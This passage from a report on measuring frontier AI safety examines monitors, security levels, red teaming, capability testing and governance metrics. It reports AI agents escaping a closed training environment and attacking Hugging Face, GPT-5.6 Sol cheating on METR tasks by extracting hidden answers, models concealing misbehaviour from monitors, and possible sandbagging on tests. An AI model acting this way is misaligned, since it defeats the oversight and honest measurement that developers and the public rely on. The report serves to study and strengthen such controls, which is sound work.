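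OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the first stage didn't flag, which gives a good estimate of what the first stage misses. If the reviewer found three bad actions in the 5%, the first stage would probably have missed about 60 in total. The estimate leaves out any bad actions that the reviewer also fails to recognise.

A monitor also has to be fast enough for someone to intervene. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

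An incident in September shows how the times add up. An agent in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the work. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that figure doesn't include the time people take to decide to give the order.

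OpenAI also measures monitorability, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I'll cheat on this test" in its reasoning before cheating is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. The same monitor might catch 95% of the first model's cheating and 60% of the second's, so a developer can't assume that a monitor's catch rate on one model will hold for another.

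Training can also make a model harder to monitor. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to leave its bad intentions out of its reasoning and still act on them. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends hiding the model's reasoning from the automated graders that score its work in training.

### Security against theft

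A company can't measure the share of thefts its security stops in the same way, because the most capable thieves attack rarely and may succeed without anyone noticing. The best-known scale for protecting model weights starts with the attacker instead. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably withstand:

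1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, which are mostly states
5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations.

RAND also gives a rough estimate of each attacker's resources. At level 3, they are comparable to ten experienced people working for several months with up to $1 million. At level 5, they are closer to a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which isn't meant to stop states, is closest to level 3.

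A developer could test a claim that its defences meet level 3 by hiring ten specialists for a few months. It can't hire the attacker at level 5, so a claim to that level has to depend mainly on the design of the defences and on expert opinion. The attackers at each level can also improve. If a model like Astra lets ten people do the work of a hundred, defences that met level 3 may no longer do so, even though the developer hasn't weakened them.

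### Several layers together

Developers rarely rely on one control. OpenAI divides its protections into four layers: alignment (training the model to behave as intended), isolation and other security measures, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a human response. It relies on these layers to different degrees at three stages.

- **Research:** OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment at this stage, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and depends mostly on isolation and monitoring.
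- **Internal use:** Employees use the model for ordinary work, where it may reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Alignment, classifiers and monitoring become more important.
- **Release:** OpenAI relies on alignment and classifiers, and also investigates suspicious users after the fact.

A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI says it evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. For training, it would like to present the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), it calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

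The numbers OpenAI has published for these judgements are mostly times, such as 30 minutes for an alert and 35 seconds for a stop, along with test results such as Astra's refusal rate. 日本時事新聞's detailed account of the November document mentions tests of alignment and monitorability before employees can use a model, but it gives no pass mark for either and no number for how much protection all the layers should provide together.

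That combined number is hard to work out even when each layer's strength is known. If layer A misses some share of attacks, the share that gets past both layers is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses})$$

Suppose two layers, A and B, each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, B misses 10% of the attacks that get past A, and together they miss 1%. But if half of the attacks that get past A also get past B, together they miss 5%.

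Testing the layers separately wouldn't reveal this. Layer B could miss 50 of the 100 attacks that beat A and another 50 of the 900 that A stopped. Its overall miss rate would still be 10%, just as in the independent case. The tester has to collect the attacks that beat A and count how many also beat B.

Layers often share weaknesses. Two classifiers trained on similar examples tend to miss the same unusual request, and a determined attacker will look for requests that get past both. Layers may also depend on the same equipment or records. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a weakness agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. Adding reviewers won't help if actions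 never reach the monitoring system. After the September escape, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, which is a better remedy than strengthening only the layer that failed.

### Checking that a control is as strong as claimed

The most direct check is red teaming, in which people or AI systems attack the control. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape their isolation. It also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. *How we measure alignment* explains that this lets OpenAI test whether its safeguards would detect and contain the misbehaviour.

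One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a series of failed ones doesn't prove that there is none. If each attack has a chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance that $n$ independent attacks all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on $p$ at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks on Claude Fable 5, but the success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, someone who ran 10,000 of them might find 30 universal jailbreaks.

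The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol either, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that somebody has since used one to get help with cyberattacks from that model, or at least has found one by other means. FAR.AI itself calls its standard for safeguards modest and says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

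Bug bounties and similar reporting programmes bring in people with ideas that the developer's own testers may not have had. For example, Anthropic has a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5. These programmes are good at finding weaknesses, but they give poor estimates of how often attacks succeed, because the developer doesn't know how many people tried and gave up. A month without reports could mean that the safeguard is strong or that nobody thought it was worth attacking.

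Outside testers can check claims that a developer has an interest in making. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and keeps editorial control over the findings, though it also does private evaluations for AI developers. Tests of internal controls need more access. METR and Redwood had access to OpenAI's code, documents and some staff, but they hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs when they announced their findings.

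In November OpenAI brought in four organisations for longer assessments. One of them, Apollo Research, will test monitorability by examining whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its controls. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Critics told WXPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was too narrow, partly because none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

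Records from real use provide evidence unavailable from artificial tests. OpenAI replayed its agents' recorded behaviour from the July attack on Hugging Face with its current monitors running. Diario TI's article *OpenAI* reports that, in the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI ran the replay itself and had expanded the monitors after learning what happened in July. The September escape was a fairer test because OpenAI didn't know about it in advance, but it was only one case.

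Records of real use are also incomplete. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. When a safeguard blocks an action, the records don't show what the model would have done next. Still, real use can correct wrong assumptions about tests. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they notice a test. A developer that relied on the tests alone would have underestimated how well those models behaved, and could make the opposite error with another model or another kind of failure.

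## Do the tests measure the capability that the level names?

A test result usually triggers controls, so a poor test can leave a dangerous model without them. A good test covers the capability that the level describes, and people or models that score well on it also succeed outside it. Repeating the test gives the same result, and the testers get the model to perform as well as it can. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, developers often do too little to check that a benchmark measures what they use it for.

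### How much of the level a test covers

Anthropic's CB-1 level is about helping someone make or obtain a weapon and then use it. Nobody can test that directly, so developers test parts of it. The Frontier Model Forum describes three approaches. A developer can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it already considers safe, which takes days. It can test one skill, such as laboratory work, that experts think is a bottleneck for attackers. Or it can simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model, which is the most realistic approach but takes far more time and money. Testing one skill works only if the experts picked the right one, because a model that is bad at inventing new pathogens may still help with something nobody tested.

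*ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology benchmark for AI agents, tests more than a quiz does, because the agent has to use software and complete several steps. Leading models match or exceed experts on it. *ABC-Bench* also reports a laboratory test of one skill, in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol that got a robot to assemble DNA. This is good evidence for that skill, but not for the benchmark's other skills or for what a person could do without a robot.

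The developer Reflection tested a larger part of the threat, but its evidence was weaker. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's model Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Graders looked for 14 elements that a plan would need to work in practice. Nobody carried out the plans, so the trial didn't cover hands-on skill, troubleshooting or access to materials. Reflection said that, because of the small number of participants and a significant outlier, it could conclude only that neither model gives novices material uplift. But those problems make it uncertain how much the models help, so they don't support that conclusion. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 also can't show what either adds to a person's own resources.

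Cyber tests can come closer to a real attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI called these results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models' new behaviour made it suspect they could do more.

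That seems right about the models' abilities, but it doesn't establish a minimum success rate against real companies. The simulation had no human defenders. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. OpenAI's Critical level is about many hardened systems, and even a perfect record in this simulation is evidence about only one.

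### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models that score highly on biology benchmarks help novices succeed in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off.

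Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support, which is a reason to use it carefully here.

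The trial had too few successes to distinguish a large benefit from none. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that, at the low rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%.

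The top of that interval is below the 2.8× that Anthropic had considered acceptable for Claude Opus 4, but the two ratios aren't comparable. Anthropic compared average marks for written plans, while Hong and colleagues compared the chances of completing one laboratory task. An attacker has to complete several. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be 2.9 times as likely. (Their own estimate for the core tasks was only 1.32, so the gains in the trial don't seem to have multiplied like this.)

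### What the trial can still show

The trial is strong evidence that benchmark scores in 2025 were a poor guide to what novices could do. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the trial's authors. Experts and professional-level forecasters overestimated both groups, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The internet group's result remains useful as a baseline for later trials.

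The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because most of it took place before GPT-5 came out. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' chats and notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. In the DNA task, people had to choose the right fragments from a collection and then assemble them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments, but only 12 of them finished the task, so the main obstacle appeared to be poor manual skill.

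But many of those 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right fragments and the right assembly method in their last attempt. Among those 29, 41% succeeded, rather than 21%. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, choosing fragments is a computational problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. They also found that newer models were much better at answering badly written questions.

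Trials of computer-based tasks show a large effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), contrasts this with the weak effect in the laboratory. It also suggests that people with university-level biology training may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. A trial with complete beginners could therefore understate how much AI helps someone with a science degree, and Anthropic gives such a person as an example of those its CB-1 level covers.

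No one appears to have published a completed laboratory trial with 2026 models. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running such trials with more capable models. Until there are results, a developer can't use the 2025 trial to show that a new model is below a biological level. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Participants varied greatly in how much they used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials, and getting these would be a serious obstacle for many attackers.

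These trials are too slow to repeat for each release. According to the post for METR, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and a team of four had worked on it for more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used biology benchmark. The post proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests still predict success in the laboratory. Between trials, a developer could release models on the basis of the quick tests, then strengthen the safeguards if the next trial showed the need. A developer that publishes its models' weights couldn't rely on this approach, because it can't take the weights back.

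### One model, three answers

METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. The measured time horizon depends almost entirely on how the testers score attempts that involve cheating.

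| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempt left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

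METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion may well be correct, but the time horizon did little to support it. The time horizon did much more to support METR's earlier judgement that the risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was low, because the whole interval for that model, from 75 to 350 minutes, was shorter than a working day.

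Faulty questions also make scores unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. OpenAI had examined 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that fixed every bug correctly could therefore score as little as 84%. The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. In June, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath.

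The two kinds of fault push scores in opposite directions. A leaked question makes a model look more capable than it is, which can lead to a false alarm. A check that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is, which can lead a developer to miss that the model has reached a level. Correcting both kinds of fault could leave the average score unchanged while changing which models score above the threshold.

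Developers increasingly use AI models to grade answers, which adds another source of error. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had warned of AI judges that overlook harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models from their own company. A judge that always favours the longer answer would be consistent, so running it again wouldn't reveal the problem. The developer has to compare the judge's grades with experts' grades for a sample of the same answers.

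### When a capable model scores low

A low score may also mean that the testers didn't get the best out of the model, and this effect can be large. On the practical virology test where human experts average about 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices would have done about twice as well by copying the models' answers. Zhang found a similar gap in the computer trial.

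Which score matters depends on the level. If the level is about what a novice can do with the model, 28% is the more direct measurement. But people learn to use new tools, and other companies build software that makes the tools easier to use, so the score the model gets on its own is a better guide to what novices may achieve in a year.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching testing effort to attackers' resources. A developer should try the prompts and tools that attackers would have, and test a version of the model with fewer restrictions to avoid mistaking refusal for inability. *ABC-Bench* left refused questions out of its scores. Leaving them out is better than marking them wrong, but it can distort the result if the model refuses mostly the difficult questions or mostly the easy ones.

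Sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, is a harder problem. The Forum wrote that models didn't yet appear to do this on their own to a significant degree. But METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR of cases in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. These findings don't show that Sol held back in METR's tests, but they make it harder to assume that a model will always perform as well as it can.

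Repeating the test doesn't help against a model that fails on purpose. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it has the ability, there is a 2% chance that it hides it in every run, and otherwise it succeeds in half of its runs. After 30 failures, the chance that it has the ability is about 2%. After 3,000 failures it is still about 2%, because nearly all of that is the chance that the model is failing on purpose.

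Testers need other kinds of evidence to reduce that doubt. They can train the model directly on the dangerous task and see whether its score rises sharply. They can also read its reasoning, or check whether it does suspiciously badly in one field compared with related ones. A model that is excellent at ordinary virology but very poor at the dangerous parts should worry them more than one that is mediocre at both. METR warns that if future models show less misbehaviour, this could mean they have learned to evade detection, and says that testing before release can't settle the question without deep access to the company's internal systems.

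### What ten runs can show

Even with a good test and an honest model, chance can decide the result when there are only a few runs. Suppose a model succeeds 3 times in 10. One common method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true success rate $p$ for which the observed rate $\hat{p}$ would not be surprising:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.3$ and $n = 10$, this gives a range from about 11% to 60%. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method, which Anterola and colleagues chose for their cyber floor, gives 7% to 65%. So if a level requires a success rate of 50%, three successes in ten can't show that the model is below it.

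The bound for failed jailbreaks applies here too. If a model fails all 30 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

Running more automated tests is often affordable. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security, so 30 runs would cost about $5,000 and 300 runs about $50,000. A company that spends billions on computing has little excuse for basing a decision on ten runs. Trials with people are harder to expand because each participant takes weeks of work. More runs against the same network reduce only the uncertainty about how the model performs on that network. To find out how it performs against networks in general, testers have to build more networks.

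### Choosing a safety margin

A developer can calculate a safety margin from the error rate it will accept. Suppose a level requires a true success rate of 50%, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of clearing a model that is exactly at the level. The table shows the highest score at which the developer could still clear a model, and how often it would fail to clear a model with a true rate of 30%.

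| Runs | Highest score that clears the model | False alarms for a model at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 success (10%) | 85% |
| 40 | 14 successes (35%) | 19% |
| 100 | 41 successes (41%) | under 1% |

With ten runs, the margin has to be 40 percentage points, and the developer would put unnecessary controls on most models at 30%. With a hundred runs, a margin of 9 points is enough. More testing therefore lets a developer use a smaller margin without taking more risk.

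This covers only chance. The Frontier Model Forum also advises leaving room for better prompts and tools, which often appear soon after a release, or treating a test result as valid for only a limited time. If such improvements could raise the success rate by 15 points before the next test, the developer has to rule out a rate of 35% today instead of 50%. With 40 runs, the developer could clear the model only if the model succeeded at most 8 times, or 20%. That is a 30-point margin below 50%, half for chance and half for better prompts and tools.

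The 15 points are invented, and no developer seems to have published a good basis for such a number. Anthropic dropped its original buffer because it lacked such a basis. Developers could estimate a buffer by comparing the scores they measured before release with the best scores anyone obtained from the same models six months later. If the typical gain were 5 points but one model in ten gained 20, a cautious developer would use a buffer closer to 20.

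A developer should also worry about errors that no interval around the estimate includes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, changing how cheating was scored moved the estimate by a factor of more than 20, while the interval under METR's usual rule spanned a factor of 8. When the aim is to rule out a capability, it makes sense to use the most pessimistic scoring that the testers consider defensible. If the model stays below the level only under more lenient scoring, the developer needs other evidence.

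The acceptable error should depend on the costs. Let $q$ be the probability that the model has reached the level, $C_M$ the cost of missing this and $C_F$ the cost of applying controls it doesn't need. Guarding the model is the better choice if

$$q > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should apply the controls whenever the probability $q$ that the model has reached the level is above 1%. To get $q$, the developer has to combine the test result with what it believed beforehand. Suppose a model's true success rate is equally likely to be 30% or 50%, and only 50% would reach the level. After three successes in ten attempts, $q$ is about 31%. The controls are then worth applying if a miss is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, even though three in ten is exactly the expected score for the weaker model.

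The Forum says that developers may err towards testing too many models, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than an extra test. That argument is easy to accept for tests, but controls on a released model are a greater burden. They can slow down people who develop vaccines or repair software, and they lose the developer customers. Missing a harmful capability could do far more harm than the controls, but the expected harm depends on how likely an attack is. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. This is only a forecast, but few other estimates in this field connect a test result to a change in risk.

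Missing a capability also does more harm if the developer has published the weights and can't add safeguards later, so that developer should use a wider margin for the same capability level.

### From "reached" to "cannot rule out"

Early safety tests were good at ruling out risk, and the Frontier Model Forum describes expert performance as a natural threshold for doing so. A model that knew less virology than a virologist was unlikely to bring a novice up to a virologist's level. This threshold assumes that a model is dangerous only once it is near expert level, which may be wrong for tasks where persistence matters more than knowledge. But comparing models with experts was an easy way for developers to settle most cases.

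Models then outscored the experts. A score above expert level can't rule out the danger, but it doesn't prove it either, as the 2025 laboratory trial showed. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. Stronger evidence takes months to gather, but a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it has to decide what to do before that evidence is available. In 2025 the leading developers began adding safeguards because they could no longer rule out the danger.

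The change also gives developers better reasons to test well. If controls are due only when tests prove that a model has reached a level, a company can avoid them by running few tests or putting little effort into them. Making controls due unless the company can rule the level out means that poor testing leads to more controls. In the table above, a developer that runs ten tests instead of a hundred gets many more false alarms, and so has to apply controls that its models don't need.

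A developer that took the standard literally would apply the strictest controls to every model, and the level would no longer distinguish between models. In practice, someone decides how much doubt is acceptable. If the developer published the deciding scores, the number of runs and the required confidence before testing, that person could not loosen the standard to allow a release.

The Forum sees a drawback to fixing the method in advance, since testers often discover flaws in a test only while running it. The post for METR still recommends that companies think in advance about which trial results would make safeguards necessary, and build those safeguards before they get the results. Filters for biological requests probably took months to develop, so a company that waits until a trial shows the danger will not have safeguards ready.

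### What outside testers can add

Business Standard notes that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. An outside team can find mistakes that a developer has missed or does not want to find. METR's work on Sol made public how much the time horizon depends on how cheating is treated. A single published number would not have shown this. Rodriguez and colleagues reinterpreted the laboratory trial without running a new one because they could read the participants' chats and notebooks. Developers could allow similar checks by sharing their own trial records, at least with vetted researchers.

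The terms of outside testing limit how independent it can be. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to their review, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on nonpublic information. METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Repeating the same test has limits as well. A second team that runs a faulty benchmark will reproduce its faults, and if both teams use the same weak prompts, they will both underestimate the model. The second team learns more by building its own test of the same capability, or by trying to get a higher score with its own methods. If it gets a higher score, the model has an ability that the developer missed.

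The highest score can, however, be too high by chance. Suppose five teams each run the same test ten times on a model with a true success rate of 30%. There is a 56% chance that at least one team will see five or more successes and conclude that the model has reached a 50% level. Teams that use the same method should therefore combine their runs, which here would give a single set of 50. If one team gets a higher score with a better method, it should repeat the test with fresh runs before anyone relies on the result.

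## How can governance processes be measured?

A good test can't prevent an unsafe release if the developer runs it too late or if the person who sees a bad result can't stop the release. Developers therefore also have to measure how well their staff follow the process for running tests and acting on the results.

It's easiest to measure whether a company has a testing policy, a safety committee or a named risk officer, which outsiders can often check on its website. It's harder to measure what people do, such as how many releases they tested on time, how long they took to act on a warning and how often managers granted exceptions. Results, including incidents and controls that didn't work, matter most but are the hardest to interpret.

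Counting a company's policies can give it credit for promises it doesn't keep. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests.

Results can mislead too. Severe harms are rare, so most developers will record none in a given year whether their controls are good or bad. A company that improves its monitoring will probably report more incidents because it finds more of them. Measures of what staff do can show problems earlier, but that doesn't mean they predict safer models.

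### Six metrics for a developer

Frontier developers don't seem to have a standard set of governance metrics. The six below would be practical because a developer could calculate them all from records it should already keep.

| Metric | What it measures | Numerator | Denominator | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases tested on time | Practice | Releases for which staff finished every required test before the decision | All releases, including those for internal use | Call a new model a minor update |
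| Warnings decided on time | Practice | Warnings on which someone with authority decided within, say, two days | All warnings at least two days old, including open ones | Log warnings late, or count "keep watching" as a decision |
| Exceptions | Practice | Times a manager waived a safety rule | Times the rule applied | Loosen the rule so that nobody needs a waiver |
| Repairs on time | Practice | Serious faults that staff fixed and retested by the deadline | All serious faults with a deadline in that period | Reclassify serious faults as minor |
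| Controls not working | Result | Controls that failed a test | All controls tested | Test only the reliable ones |
| Incidents found by outsiders | Result | Incidents that an outsider reported first | All known incidents | Log many trivial incidents found in-house |

Much of the gaming of these measures involves changing which cases are counted. Suppose a developer releases 12 models in a year and finishes the tests on time for nine of them, or 75%. If it then reclassifies two of the three late ones as minor updates, its score rises to 90% without any more testing. To prevent this, the developer could define "release" before the year starts, for example as any new set of weights that staff or customers can use.

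Measures of response time can also easily leave out open cases. Suppose staff settle six of ten warnings within two days, and the other four are still open after two months. If the company reports only the median time for settled warnings, it will report two days or less. The share of all warnings settled within two days, 60%, is a fairer measure.

The company also has to choose which event ends the measurement. In the September incident at OpenAI, the monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the work. Both times are worth recording, but only the longer one includes the time people took to act.

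A low exception rate is hard to interpret without a log of rule changes, because a company can avoid granting exceptions by changing the rules instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some developers had weakened commitments in their frameworks without a clear justification. Unless the log also gives the reasons for each change, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from an unjustified weakening of the rules.

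A developer that reports a failure rate for its controls should also report what share of them it tested. If it has 100 controls, tests 20 and finds one broken, it can report a failure rate of 5%, but it hasn't checked whether the other 80 work.

These percentages come from small numbers. With 12 releases a year, one late test changes the score by about eight percentage points. Missing the deadline for a small translation model is also much less serious than missing it for the company's most capable model. A developer should therefore publish the counts and name the releases for which it missed the deadline.

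### Process levels in ISO/IEC 33020

A process level combines several judgements about a process into one rating. The best-known general scheme is the international standard ISO/IEC 33020 (2019), which is designed for processes in any field. It calls its ratings "process capability levels", but they do not measure what an AI model can do. The right-hand column of the table below applies each level to testing before release.

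| Level | Name | What it could mean for testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Staff don't test, or the tests don't achieve their purpose |
| 1 | Performed | The tests achieve their purpose, perhaps through improvisation |
| 2 | Managed | Someone plans the tests, assigns staff, follows progress and keeps the records in order |
| 3 | Established | Every team works from a standard company procedure |
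| 4 | Predictable | The company uses measurements to keep the process within set limits |
| 5 | Innovating | The company keeps improving the process as models and threats change |

Each level above 0 has its own attributes, which are features that assessors look for in the process. Level 1 has one attribute, whether the process achieves its purpose, and each higher level has two. Assessors judge how far the company has achieved each attribute, as a percentage, and put the result into one of four bands:

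- **Not achieved:** 0 to 15%
- **Partially achieved:** more than 15%, up to 50%
- **Largely achieved:** more than 50%, up to 85%
- **Fully achieved:** more than 85%.

To reach a level, a process must at least largely achieve that level's own attributes and fully achieve those of every level below it.

Suppose assessors rate a developer's pre-release testing. They give it 95% for achieving its purpose, the level 1 attribute. At level 2, they give it 88% for how well staff plan and manage the work, but only 60% for how well they manage its documents, because many test reports don't record which version of the model staff tested.

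The process reaches level 2, because 95% counts as fully achieved and both 88% and 60% are above 50%. It can't reach level 3, which requires both level 2 attributes to be above 85%. Even if the company had an excellent standard procedure that every team followed, the 60% would block level 3 until the company fixed its records.

An average would hide this weakness. The three scores average 81%, and excellent scores for the level 3 and 4 attributes would raise the average further. Under the ISO/IEC rule, a company cannot make up for poor records with sophisticated statistics, which is sensible because the statistics would depend on those records.

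The rule also makes small disagreements matter. If one assessor gives the documents 84% and another gives them 87%, only the second rating would allow the process to reach level 3. ISO/IEC explain in the draft of a related standard, 33063, that the 33020 levels and rating scale need a set of supporting indicators before anyone can use them for a consistent assessment. Without these indicators, two assessors may mean different things by 60%. For test records, one indicator might be that every report gives the model version, the prompts and the number of runs.

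Averaging ratings across several releases can also hide a failure. If a process works perfectly for nine releases and staff skip it for the tenth, the average is 90%, which is in the top band even if the tenth release was the most dangerous. Assessors can avoid this by rating releases of high-risk models separately.

The rating depends even more on how the developer defines the purpose of the process. If the purpose of testing is to complete a list of benchmarks before release, a well-organised team can easily score 95%. If the purpose is to find out whether a model has reached a capability level, the team also needs tests that measure the right ability and bring out the model's best performance. Without such tests, an efficient team with perfect records could still be at level 0 for that purpose. A developer that publishes a process level should therefore publish the purpose with it.

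### Maturity models for AI

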